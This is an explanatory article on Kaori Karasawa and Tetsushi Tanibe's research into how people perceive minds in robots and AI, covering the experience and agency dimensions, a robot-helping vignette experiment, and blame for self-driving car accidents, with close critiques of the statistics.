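# Kaori Karasawa's research on how people perceive minds in robots and AI

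## The two dimensions of perceived mind and Karasawa's research

Kaori Karasawa is a Japanese social psychologist and a professor at the University of Tokyo. Much of her research concerns how people infer what others think and feel, and how they then judge them for it. This includes work on mind perception, meaning a person's judgment that some entity has mental capacities. With her colleagues, especially Tetsushi Tanibe, Karasawa has studied when people attribute minds to robots, AI systems, groups and the dead, and how this affects their moral judgments. If a participant rates a household robot as able to feel pleasure, the rating shows how the participant perceives the robot, not whether it can feel pleasure.

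The studies take their basic model from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper by three psychologists at Harvard. They found that people perceive minds on two scales, which they named experience and agency. They were testing an assumption that earlier researchers had generally made, that people place things on a single scale from less mind to more.

### How the survey produced two scales

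Gray and colleagues ran a web survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that interacts with people through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Visitors saw a picture and a short description of each character, then chose one of 24 questionnaires. Eighteen each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The other six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

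Each questionnaire covered all 78 possible pairs of characters. For each pair, respondents marked on a five-point scale which character had more of the capacity, for example whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. 2,040 people completed 2,399 questionnaires, or about a hundred per question. The researchers then averaged the answers to give each character one score for every capacity.

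That gives a table of thirteen rows and eighteen columns, which factor analysis can simplify. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, the two columns carry much the same information, and one underlying scale could replace both. Factor analysis looks for a small number of such scales, called factors, that can reproduce all the columns fairly well. Each capacity has a "loading" on each factor, which here is the correlation between the two, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise and fall together perfectly).

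The 18 capacities fell into two factors, experience and agency. Experience (経験性 in Japanese) is the perceived capacity to feel, and it covered eleven of them: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency (行為性) is the perceived capacity to think, plan, intend and control oneself, and it covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some of the loadings in Gray and colleagues' supplement indicate how clean the split was.

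| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Hunger is at the experience end and self-control is at the agency end. Consciousness is almost exactly in the middle and counts as "experience" by a margin of only .02, so a high experience score does not show that people judged something to be conscious.

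Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. These percentages are for the factors before rotation, the last step of the analysis, which turns the two axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, each factor accounts for about 48%, calculated by squaring and adding up the published loadings. The 88% means that most of the differences among these thirteen characters run along one line, from things with hardly any mind up to the adult human. It does not mean that experience counts for eleven times as much as agency when people judge a mind. The old assumption of a single scale was a decent approximation, and the case for a second scale depends on the characters that lie well away from the line.

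God and the baby are the clearest examples. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, and they gave the baby the opposite. Adults scored high on both. Tanibe later redrew the diagram in an article on AI and moral judgment (*人工知能による判断の自動化と道徳的問題*), placing the robot at almost no experience and some agency. Bownds (2011), in *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology*, quotes a later summary by Wegner and co-workers that groups gods and robots together because people see both as capable mainly of agency. The grouping is fair for the type of mind, though God had much more agency than the robot.

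### The link with moral judgment

The six personal judgments made the model useful for studying morality. Four of them correlated with both dimensions (r = .38 to .72): liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and believing that it has a soul. The remaining two differed in which dimension they correlated with more strongly.

In one question, respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated at .82 with agency and only .22 with experience. In the other, they judged which character they would find it more painful to harm, and their answers correlated at .85 with experience and .26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected these results with a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who do right or wrong, and moral patients, who have right or wrong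 done to them. In their interpretation, people hold an entity responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and grant it rights to the extent that they see experience in it.

These correlations are based on average ratings of thirteen characters, so one unusual character, such as God, can shift them considerably. The study did not test whether making a character seem more capable of feeling changed people's moral judgments. Respondents may have been reluctant to hurt the baby because they thought it could suffer, but they may equally have thought it could suffer because they already wanted to protect it. Both answers may also have come from something else, such as fondness for babies.

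The term "rights" also overstates what the survey measured. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) pointed out in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* that the evidence on rights came from a single question about reluctance to harm, and that it is unclear what harming means for something that cannot feel pain. They gave this and the missing causal evidence as reasons for running their own experiment.

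The respondents were volunteers who had mostly followed links from other psychology sites. About 78% were white and 70% Christian, and their background made some difference to their answers. The researchers compared groups of respondents, such as men and women or Democrats and Republicans, on every character and both dimensions. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about twelve. Republicans, for instance, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. It was therefore unclear whether the same two dimensions would appear in Japan, but at least in the robot experiment, Japanese participants' ratings sorted into the same two sets of capacities.

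### From responsibility to robots

Karasawa began studying robots after some 25 years of work on how people hold one another responsible. According to the University of Tokyo's undated outline of her career, she received her doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1992. She then taught at several institutions in and around Nagoya, moved to the University of Tokyo in 2006 and became a full professor there in 2010. In 2019 she became president of the Japanese Society of Social Psychology.

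The University of Tokyo's *Publications* list for Karasawa includes a 1992 paper with Bernard Weiner, a psychologist well known for his theory of how people explain success, failure and misfortune. Another paper from that year dealt with how "onset" responsibility (for getting into a problem) and "offset" responsibility (for getting out of it) each affect people's willingness to help. This distinction closely resembles the one she and Tanibe used almost thirty years later to study accidents with self-driving cars. In between, she studied similar questions about unemployment, economic inequality, crime victims and forgiveness. The university's *KARASAWA Kaori* profile still gives her research theme as judgments of organizational responsibility.

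Karasawa's career outline lists three research themes: "Mind reading and moral judgments", beliefs about free will, and method and science communication. The first concerns how people infer someone's intentions, motives and feelings, judge the person on that basis, and then help, blame or forgive them. She writes that she has extended this work to inferences about the minds of robots and AI, in a project with engineers. Several of her conference talks from 2018 and 2019, with Tanibe, were about robots in elderly care, a subject she had studied before, and whether seeing such a robot as lifelike, or as having a mind, affects the intention to use it.

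### What "reading too much" means in her book

In 2017 Karasawa published a book in Japanese, *なぜ心を読みすぎるのか* (*Naze Kokoro wo Yomisugirunoka*, roughly "Why do we read too much into minds?"). Her English summary on the University of Tokyo's page for the book describes it as being about people reading other people, rather than seeing minds where there are none. When we see a man help someone, the act looks admirable or dishonest depending on whether we decide he did it out of goodness or to put the other person in his debt.

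The "too much" refers to biases in this process. Ibo discusses them in *唐沢かおり著『なぜ心を読みすぎるのか』*, one of three reviews that a Japanese ethics journal ran in 2018. The main example there is the tendency to explain what people do too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. Karasawa was wary of concluding that such biases always need correcting. Kodama (2018), in *唐沢かおり著『なぜ心を読みすぎるのか』*, thought that she leaned too far towards leaving them alone. In her response, *書評に対するリプライ*, Karasawa (2018) accepted that some need correcting, such as those behind discrimination or wrongful convictions. But whoever corrects a judgment has to decide in which direction and by how much, and she doubted that psychologists can usually justify that decision. She did not extend the argument to machines, so it would be wrong to cite the book as a warning against seeing minds in robots.

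Its sixth chapter bears indirectly on robots. There she presents the Harvard survey and asks which dimension moral concern for others depends on. According to Ibo, she framed this as a dispute between Kant (agency) and Hume (experience) and found that several results in social psychology favoured Hume. Ibo objected that neither philosopher fits the role, because Kant's respect is directed primarily at the moral law, and Hume's sympathy responds to feelings that someone actually has rather than to the recognition that they can have feelings.

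Karasawa conceded that her philosophy might be shaky but maintained the psychological point that people must take something to be capable of suffering before they can feel for it. If something falls on a desk, for example, nobody feels sorry for the desk or asks whether it is all right. Her point seems right about sympathy, but it is less clear whether it covers moral concern in general. Suzuki (2018), in *唐沢かおり著『なぜ心を読みすぎるのか』*, raised the difficult case of God, who scores low on experience, yet nobody feels free to harm God for that reason.

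Suzuki also raised a puzzle about agency. People see little of it in either children or groups they despise, yet they protect the children and mistreat the groups. Karasawa tentatively answered that the treatment depends on whether the person counts as one of us. She also suggested that the attitude may come first, and that people may then infer things about the other's mind to justify it. If the same holds for robots, people who are fond of a robot would see feelings in it because they are fond of it, and the correlation between perceived experience and moral concern would be weak evidence that perceiving experience causes the concern.

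### Later work and the division of labour

Karasawa's surveys on smart cities and on the acceptance of automated vehicles are a separate line of work on personal data and perceived risks and benefits. Her publication list ends in 2022. Searches for later papers of hers on robots or AI found only one, a 2024 paper listed in the curriculum vitae of her frequent co-author Takaaki Hashimoto. It concerns what younger and older people feel when a computer-graphics character responds to them emotionally.

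The robot and AI studies are joint work, and the published contribution statement for the 2017 experiment lists what each author did. Tanibe, who received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2021, ran the study, analysed the data and wrote the first draft. Karasawa worked on the idea and method with Tanibe and Hashimoto, obtained the funding, supervised the work and helped revise the text.

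## Helping a robot and seeing a capacity for pleasure in it

Gray and colleagues' survey showed that perceived mind and moral judgment are related, but not whether a moral situation can itself change how much mind people see in something. According to the theory of dyad completion, it can, because people understand a moral act through a mental template with two roles, an agent who intends the act and a patient who feels the result. If a man in a story deliberately damages a machine, for example, the act looks wrong, yet nobody seems to be suffering. People would then complete the pair by seeing a capacity for pain in the machine.

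Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) ran five experiments on this in *The Harm-Made Mind*. Four concerned victims without an obvious mind: a patient in a vegetative state, a robot and a corpse. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes one story in which a nurse unplugs the patient's food supply every night, hoping to collect money when the patient dies. Other participants read that the nurse cared for the patient properly.

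The robot story was about George, a complex social robot that can detect and show emotions. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) later reused the story and described it in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. George's caretaker, Dr. Richardson, envies the robot's creator and keeps stabbing a scalpel into George's sensors. In the comparison story, he regularly oils George's circuits.

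People who read about intentional harm rated the victim as more able to feel pain and as having more agency and experience in general. Unintentional harm did not have the same effect. In a statement that Live Science quoted, Ward suggested that when people sense a wrong, they assume it must have a victim. In the fifth experiment, however, participants who read about a woman whose boss abused her saw her as less aware and less able to feel pain than participants who read a version without abuse. Dyad completion does not predict that drop, and Ward and his co-authors explained it as dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to a victim. They therefore limited their claim about harm to entities whose minds people already doubt.

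### The HK-12 experiment

If the template covers moral acts in general, helping a robot should lead people to perceive more mind in it, just as harming it does. Tanibe and colleagues pointed out that Ward's group had tested only harm. They reasoned that help is associated with pleasure, so people should see more capacity for pleasure in a robot that someone has helped. They expected the effect to be stronger for people who imagined helping the robot themselves. They also wanted to know whether perceiving more mind would change how people thought the robot should be treated, which Ward's group had not examined.

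Their vignette study used a story about HK-12, a humanlike housework robot belonging to a relative's family. It cleans, does the washing and plays with the children, and the family treasures it. A few years after they bought it, the participant visits, notices that the housework is undone, and finds HK-12 moving its hands and arms meaninglessly. The next sentence differed across four versions. In the two "actor" versions, the participant either repaired the robot or moved it to the next room. In the two "observer" versions, the relative did one or the other. This 2 × 2 design let the researchers test whether helping matters, whether perspective matters, and whether the effect of helping depends on perspective, which is called an interaction.

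The researchers and five undergraduate assistants sent the survey link to people they knew. The final sample was 129 people (65 women and 64 men) with an average age of 21.8. Half read the story in about 32 seconds or less. Before reading it, participants answered questions on psychopathy, here meaning a callous attitude to others. Earlier work had linked psychopathy to seeing less capacity for experience in humans and animals, so Tanibe and colleagues adjusted their results for it.

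After the story, participants rated how good or bad the act was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.36 for repairing the robot and 4.16 for moving it, which was close to the neutral midpoint, as intended. Participants then rated HK-12 on the 18 capacities from the Harvard survey, on a scale from 1 ("not capable at all") to 7 ("very capable").

Participants answered two sets of questions about their attitudes toward HK-12, both on six-point scales. The first was a moral rights scale with five statements: HK-12 should be treated with compassion, protected from harm and treated equally to humans, and it is morally wrong to harm it or to throw it away. In the second, they rated how reluctant they would be to throw HK-12 away while it still worked, and to hit it with a bat.

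### What helping changed

Tanibe and colleagues compared the groups with F tests. F is large when the difference between groups is large relative to the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, a result is significant if p is below .05, and psychologists often call results with p between .05 and .10 "marginal".

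| Outcome | Helping, among actors | Helping, among observers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pleasure | F = 8.54, p = .004 | F = 0.03, p = .872 | F = 4.55, p = .035 |
| Whole experience scale | F = 2.98, p = .087 | F = 0.54, p = .463 | F = 3.23, p = .075 |
| Moral rights | F = 4.34, p = .039 | F = 0.12, p = .730 | F = 3.31, p = .071 |
| Reluctance to throw away | F = 4.78, p = .031 | F = 2.17, p = .144 | F = 6.89, p = .010 |
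| Reluctance to hit | no separate test | no separate test | F = 0.07, p = .786 |

People who imagined repairing HK-12 thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. They also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. People who read about a relative repairing it showed none of these effects.

The evidence is uneven, though. The main finding concerns one question out of eighteen. Tanibe and colleagues did not choose that question arbitrarily, since they had predicted an effect on pleasure in particular, but the effect across all eleven experience items was only marginal. The difference between actors and observers was also marginal for moral rights, so that result does not firmly show that helping affects only the people who do it. The study also tested five outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, so p-values of .031 and .039 are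 not strong evidence.

Helping had no effect on reluctance to hit the robot (p = .574). The average answer was above five in every condition, which left hardly any room for an increase. Tanibe and colleagues suggested that most people would refuse to hit anything with a bat. They describe the scale as having seven points in their discussion but six in their method section, and a six-point scale would leave even less room for an increase.

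Psychopathy predicted perceived pleasure more strongly than helping did (F = 11.96, against 5.45 for helping across both perspectives). More callous participants saw less capacity for pleasure in HK-12 and granted it fewer rights.

### The mediation analysis

Tanibe and colleagues argued that helping a robot made people see a capacity for pleasure in it, and that seeing this capacity improved their attitudes. They supported this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of helping on an attitude into two parts. The indirect part is how much helping raises perceived pleasure, multiplied by how much the attitude rises with perceived pleasure among people who read about the same act. The direct part is the rest of the effect.

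The researchers used bootstrapping to see how precise their estimate of the indirect effect was. Software drew 5,000 random samples from the existing participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the effect for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, and the effect counts as significant if that interval excludes zero. Among actors, the intervals were 0.092 to 0.659 for moral rights and 0.097 to 0.862 for reluctance to throw HK-12 away. Among observers, they were −0.090 to 0.084 and −0.217 to 0.184, so there was no sign of an indirect effect.

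The intervals for actors exclude zero, but they do not show that perceived pleasure caused the better attitudes. The experiment randomly assigned people to help or not to help, but it only measured how much they saw a capacity for pleasure in the robot. The link between perceived pleasure and attitudes is therefore a correlation, with the same weakness as the Harvard survey. People who warmed to HK-12 may have answered both sets of questions generously, or their concern for it may have come before they saw pleasure in it. A model with the order reversed would use the same correlations.

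Tanibe and colleagues also wrote that perceived pleasure "completely mediated" the effect, meaning that no significant direct effect remained. But a direct effect can easily go undetected in a small group.

### Checking the printed numbers

How small the group was can be worked out from an oddity in the effect sizes. The article uses partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It follows from F and the error degrees of freedom, a number slightly below the sample size:

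partial eta squared = F / (F + error degrees of freedom)

For perceived pleasure among actors, the article reports F(1, 124) = 8.54, so the effect size should be 8.54 / 132.54 = .064, but the printed value is .143. That value and the other three effect sizes for actors would be correct with 51 error degrees of freedom, and those for observers would be correct with 72. An analysis of one perspective alone, with two conditions and one control variable, uses three degrees of freedom, so these numbers imply 54 actors and 75 observers. The total, 129, matches the reported sample size.

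The effect sizes most likely describe each perspective separately, while the F and p values use everyone. If so, the p-values are still valid, but .143 is not comparable with the .042 printed for helping across the whole sample. The positive findings would also come from about 54 people, or about 27 per version of the story if they were evenly split.

The count of excluded participants also looks wrong, but this is harmless. Tanibe and colleagues report that 186 people opened the survey and that they excluded 31, which would leave 155. The reasons they list account for 57 people: 26 did not finish, 24 gave wrong answers about the story, four spent too little or too much time on it, and three gave suspicious answers to check questions. Excluding all 57 leaves the correct 129. The figure of 31 evidently omits the 26 who did not finish. The 24 people who failed the questions about the story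 are a more serious concern because they were excluded after random assignment. If one version was harder to remember than another, the remaining groups may have differed from the start, and the researchers do not say which versions those 24 had read.

### Other explanations

The results count fairly strongly against the explanation that participants simply rated a repaired robot as more capable than one still waving its arms about in the next room. Observers also read about a successful repair, but their ratings of pleasure hardly changed. On throwing HK-12 away, they must have leaned slightly in the opposite direction, because the interaction (F = 6.89) could not otherwise be larger than the effect among actors alone (F = 4.78). The agency ratings would have been a more direct check, since a working robot should score higher on planning and memory, but Tanibe and colleagues report no test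 of them.

The wording of the story is a bigger problem, because the help version adds an emotion as well as a good deed. Actors in the help condition read "You worried about HK-12 and repaired it with a screwdriver", while those in the control condition read only that they moved it to an adjacent room. Worrying about someone already implies that things can go well or badly for them. Observers read that a relative worried. Only actors who repaired the robot were told that they themselves cared about it, and only their ratings rose. The result may therefore be due to the worry rather than the repair. A version in which the participant worries about HK-12 but can only move it would separate the two.

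The observer versions also contain physical details that the actor versions lack. The relative repairs the robot's chest with a screwdriver held in the right hand, or lifts the robot by grasping its chest. These details may make HK-12 seem more like an appliance. People may also be reluctant to throw the robot away simply because they dislike discarding something they have just mended, whatever they think of its mind.

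The lack of any effect among observers is a problem for dyad completion itself, since Ward's participants were all observers. Tanibe and colleagues had expected the effect to be weaker among observers, but not absent. They suggested that a short text does not make an onlooker imagine the scene vividly, and that bad events prompt people to look for an intention more than good ones do. These explanations are plausible, but they offered them after seeing the results, and they called for further research on whether watching someone else do good has the effect at all.

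### Later tests with kindness and harm

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead of a story. Each of 253 participants saw a human or robotic face with a hand holding out either a flower or a taser, and half of the faces had a burn. The burn raised the perceived capacity for experience (p = .01) and for pain (p = .002). Neither rating differed significantly between the flower and the taser. Küster and Swiderska noted that dyad completion could still be correct, because a kind act and a cruel one should both lead people to see the face as a patient. The study had no picture of a neutral act, so its results could not show whether both acts had raised the ratings or neither had.

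Wieringa and colleagues reused the story of George and Dr. Richardson in two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Half the participants read about George being harmed and half about George being oiled. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that describing George as emotional had inflated the original effect, so they told some participants that the robot could detect and show emotions and others that it could not.

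Harm raised the perceived capacity for pain slightly in both experiments (p = .014 and p < .001). When George was described as emotional, the average rose from 2.61 to 2.95 in the first experiment and from 2.14 to 2.73 in the second, on a scale where 4 is neutral. Most participants still disagreed that the robot could feel pain. Harm explained only 1 to 2% of the variation, while the description of George's emotional abilities explained 8% and 14%. The description did not significantly strengthen the effect of harm, although the researchers had suspected it would.

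Harm to the robot had no detectable total effect on perceived mind as a whole. The estimated effect was −0.05 points in the first experiment (95% interval −0.25 to 0.15) and −0.01 in the second (−0.17 to 0.15). In the mediation analyses, each total was the sum of a positive indirect effect through perceived pain (0.13 and 0.20) and a negative direct effect (−0.18 and −0.21). Wieringa and colleagues interpreted this as people humanising and dehumanising the robot at the same time. They suggested that an automatic reaction to the harm may conflict with a later impulse to justify it.

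The negative direct effect may have a simpler explanation. The direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect, so if harm raises the pain rating and leaves the other ratings unchanged, the analysis will produce a negative direct effect to balance the positive indirect one, even if nobody has dehumanised anything. On this reading, a moral act mainly changes how people perceive the one feeling that the act calls for. The HK-12 result looks similar, with a clear effect on pleasure and a marginal one on the experience scale as a whole.

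The comparison story in the George experiments involves oiling the robot's circuits, which is itself a kind of care. If kindness makes people see more mind in a robot, the experiments would underestimate the effect of harm. Wieringa and colleagues thought this unlikely because their participants were onlookers, and onlookers in the HK-12 experiment had not reacted to kindness.

All of these participants judged robots they had only read about or seen in pictures. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that Wieringa has since asked people to shake a real robot, which in some cases made a crying sound. According to the magazine, people may feel worse for robots that make sounds of pain and may even treat them more gently.

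### Reluctance to eat a talking jelly

The HK-12 experiment could not show that perceived experience changes how people want to treat a thing. One way to test this is to change the perceived experience and see whether attitudes change too. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with a small figure made of gelatin, sugar and apple juice. It had arms and eyes drawn in edible ink, and air pumped into two chambers made it sway.

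The researchers showed 1,094 Japanese adults two videos of about 90 seconds each. In one, the figure gave calm advice in a low synthetic male voice, a role modelled on a god or a strict mentor. In the other, it made baby-like sounds and seemed pleased, frightened or angry as a person waved at it and showed it toys. Participants rated the figure in each video on the 18 capacities, then said how much they would want to eat it and how guilty they would feel if they had to.

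The videos strongly affected perceived mind but had little effect on the moral answers. The adviser scored much higher on agency (r = .80, where the maximum is 1), and the baby scored much higher on experience (r = .72). People were slightly more reluctant to eat the adviser than the baby (r = .27), though the median answer was 5 out of 7 for both. If perceived experience drives moral concern, they should have been more reluctant to eat the baby. Guilt did not differ significantly (p = .103).

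Shimoyama and colleagues also wrote that they found no significant relationship between perceived mind and either reluctance or guilt, but their tests do not support that. They found no significant difference between the correlations for agency and experience, which does not show whether either correlation differs from zero. Guilt correlated at .185 with experience and .138 with agency, and reluctance at .085 and .089. With 1,094 people, any correlation above about .06 is significant at the usual level. People who saw more mind in the jelly expected to feel a little more guilt, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

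The lack of a difference in guilt is also only limited evidence against the theory. The baby video raised perceived experience but lowered perceived agency. Since guilt rose slightly with both, their effects on guilt may have cancelled out. Disgust and the strangeness of the food probably affected the answers as well, and neither would matter much to someone deciding whether to throw away a household robot. A better test would change how much the figure seems to feel while keeping its apparent intelligence the same.

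## Perceived mind and responsibility for a self-driving car accident

In the Harvard survey, people thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. If this applies to machines too, people who see an AI as deciding and acting for itself should hold it responsible for harm it causes and hold the humans involved less responsible, just as few people blame a taxi passenger for the driver's mistake. Tanibe and Karasawa tested this in two studies about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. In both, blaming the AI did not reduce the blame placed on its maker.

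### The 2017 study and its four penalties

It is hard to tell what people mean when they call an AI "responsible". Tanibe and Karasawa (2017) pointed out in *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars* that nobody knows what an AI would find painful, so it is unclear what would have to happen to it for it to take responsibility for an accident. They therefore asked about specific penalties as well as responsibility.

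They recruited 51 students and others on a university campus, aged 18 to 52. Participants first answered five questions about how readily they see human-like minds and feelings in objects. They then read about U, an office worker who commutes in a car driven entirely by an AI. One day a woman tries to cross at an intersection with poor visibility, and the car is slow to brake. It brakes hard at almost the same moment U notices her, but it hits and kills her.

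Participants rated how much the AI, the car's maker and the user each caused the accident, and how responsible each was. They also rated their support for four penalties: banning use of the crashed car, stopping sales of the model, making the maker pay compensation and making the user pay compensation. The researchers intended the ban as a penalty for the AI. All ratings used five-point scales.

| Predictor | Ban the crashed car | Stop selling the model | Maker pays | User pays |
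|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | −.047 | −.073 | −.006 | .041 |
| Responsibility of the maker | .370 | .509 | .582 | .109 |
| Responsibility of the user | .056 | −.064 | −.163 | .696 |
| Tendency to see minds in objects | .242 | .159 | .069 | −.138 |

These are standardised regression coefficients. The .509 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in how responsible they hold the maker, and have the same scores on the other three predictors, their support for stopping sales will differ by about half a standard deviation. Only four of the sixteen coefficients are significant. Three link the maker's perceived responsibility to the first three penalties, and the fourth links the user's perceived responsibility to the user paying. The AI's perceived responsibility did not significantly predict any of the penalties, including the ban on the car it was driving.

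Tanibe and Karasawa concluded that participants asked about the AI's responsibility were really judging the maker's. As further evidence, they cited a positive correlation between the two ratings (r = .27, p = .065). This is weak support, because the ratings share about 7% of their variation, and two versions of the same question should agree far more closely. The correlation does make it unlikely that people who blamed the AI more blamed the maker much less, since its 95% confidence interval, with 51 people, runs from about −.01 to .51.

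Another possible explanation for the penalty results is that participants did consider the AI responsible in some sense but found nothing on the list that would punish an AI. Tanibe and Karasawa acknowledged that people may have seen the ban as one more penalty for the maker. The ban could also be a safety measure, since someone can want a dangerous car off the road without wanting to punish it. And if the same software drives every other car of that model, banning one car hardly affects the AI.

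### The people who see minds in objects

Tanibe and Karasawa found that people who saw the AI as more of a cause of the accident also held it more responsible if they seldom see minds in objects, but the two ratings were unrelated among people who often do. If perceived mind leads to responsibility, the link should have been stronger among people who readily see minds in objects.

Ratings of the maker's responsibility followed the same pattern. People who seldom see minds in objects held the maker more responsible the more they saw the AI as the cause. People who often see minds in objects rated the maker's responsibility at about 3 to 4 out of 5 even if they did not think the AI had caused the accident.

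Tanibe and Karasawa suggested that the first group saw the car as an ordinary product, whose maker is responsible for its defects. The second group may have seen the AI as acting on its own, and blamed the maker for selling something it could not control. The researchers expected this second attitude to spread as AI becomes more autonomous, so makers might be blamed even for accidents their AI did not cause.

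A sample of 51 people is small for these conclusions. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about .38 or larger. For a correlation of .20, it would need nearly 200 people, and interactions like this one are usually harder to detect than simple correlations. The scale also measured attitudes to objects in general, and the researchers agreed that they should have measured how much mind people saw in this particular AI. They also did not vary the story. Without a version in which a human drives or the car is less autonomous, the study cannot show whether the AI's autonomy made any difference.

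### Fault and duty in the 2021 study

Tanibe and Karasawa (2021), in *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident*, again used a story about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. People who saw the AI as a cause also tended to see the maker and the user as causes. This time the researchers asked specifically about the minds of autonomous machines, and people who thought these machines had capacities such as intention saw the maker as more of a cause. The original prediction was that an AI with its own intentions would draw attention away from the company that built it. Tanibe and Karasawa concluded that people do not see an AI as acting independently of humans, even if they think it is autonomous.

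They also distinguished two meanings of responsibility. Problem responsibility (問題責任) is being at fault for an event, and solution responsibility (解決責任) is having the duty to deal with its consequences. The two often fall on different people. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the child is at fault, but the parents have to pay for the glass.

Tanibe's 2022 article on AI and moral judgment includes a diagram of how these judgments were related. It is a path model, in which each arrow has a coefficient for how strongly one judgment predicts another. The arrow from the AI as a cause to the maker as a cause has a coefficient of .597. The one from the maker as a cause to the maker's problem responsibility has .684. As in the mediation analysis of the HK-12 experiment, their product is the indirect link, here from blaming the AI to seeing the maker as a cause to finding the maker at fault.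 Adding the direct link, .095, gives the total:

.597 × .684 + .095 = .503

The diagram shows .504, and the difference is due to rounding. About four fifths of the total runs through how much people see the maker as a cause, and the direct link is not significant. Among people who see the maker as equally a cause, those who see the AI as more of a cause do not find the maker noticeably more at fault. For the user, the indirect link is much weaker, at about .17 (.245 × .675).

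The results differed for solution responsibility, the duty to deal with the consequences. The more people saw the AI as a cause of the accident, the more of this duty they gave the maker, with a total link of .478. The direct part of that link, .208, was significant even after the analysis accounted for how far people saw the maker itself as a cause.

Tanibe and Karasawa's summary goes too far in saying that people gave the maker the duty to put things right without holding it at fault for the accident. The total link was slightly larger for problem responsibility than for solution responsibility, so people who blamed the AI usually found the maker at fault too. Only the direct links differ, and their coefficients, .208 and .095, are not far apart. Although only one of them is significant, the difference between them may not be.

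These figures are also correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. The model assumes that people first decide what caused the accident and then who is responsible, but someone who wants the company to pay may call the company a cause for that reason. Some people also choose high numbers on every scale, which by itself would make ratings of the AI, the maker and the user rise together. This habit probably does not fully explain the correlations, because it should affect the maker and the user about equally, and the AI's link with the maker (.597) was more than twice as strong as its link with the user (.245).

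The distinction between fault and duty seems to derive from the one between "onset" and "offset" responsibility in Karasawa's early paper on helping. This is an inference, since neither the abstract of the 2021 paper nor Tanibe's article connects the two, and both could come from a common source in research on helping. The two distinctions also apply to different people. Onset and offset responsibility concern whether a person who needs help caused the trouble or could end it. In the car accident, the victim is dead, and the question is which of the others owes something.

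### How much responsibility people give to machines

In his doctoral thesis, *人工知能に対する認知とその社会的影響*, Tanibe concluded that people did not see AI as morally responsible, however autonomous it was. Other experiments suggest this is too absolute. Tanibe's article describes research in which an AI made racially biased parole decisions, or a robot misjudged a participant's score in a task and cut their reward. Participants held the AI or the robot partly responsible, though the average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. They assigned almost no responsibility to simpler machines such as a vending machine.

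Tanibe took the low averages to mean that people lean against the idea of a responsible AI. But the contrast with the vending machine roughly fits the agency model's prediction that people hold a machine more responsible the more it seems to act for itself. So the first half of the prediction has some support, at least outside car accidents, but the second half, that people hold humans less responsible as a result, fails.

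A Japanese research project led by the philosopher Kazuya Matsuura held a mock trial about a self-driving car accident, showed the audience a video of the crash, and then gave them a questionnaire. According to the project's final report, *自律機械と市民をつなぐ責任概念の策定*, respondents tended to hold the maker or the occupants responsible and seldom thought of the machine that had been driving. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so they may not be typical of the public.

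In *自動運転 AI へのリスク許容度が責任帰属判断に与える影響の分析*, a master's thesis at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Shiraishi (2026) asked people to choose the party most responsible for a self-driving car accident. The maker was the dominant choice in the English version of the survey, while answers to the Japanese version were more evenly spread across the user, the maker and the AI. Shiraishi interpreted this as a cultural difference, but the evidence is shaky because the thesis gives inconsistent sample sizes and prints the same regression results for both languages. It is also unclear which group blamed the AI more, since English-language respondents chose it more often when they imagined being the user, and Japanese-language respondents chose it more often when they judged someone else's accident.

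An AI's involvement can also make an act seem less wrong, which reduces the total blame. In another experiment in Tanibe's thesis, participants read that a bank's loan screening disadvantaged women. They thought this was less unfair if an AI had done the screening than if a person had. This effect is probably smaller for a death on the road, since nobody doubts that it is bad.

### Drivers, passengers and auditors

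Neither of Tanibe and Karasawa's studies compared the AI with a human driver. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) did so in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, which reports seven experiments with a total of 2,668 participants. A vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way each time, but its occupant was either the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them controlled the vehicle. Participants held the occupants of both driverless vehicles more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. This was true in China and South Korea, and whether or not the occupant was in the vehicle at the time.

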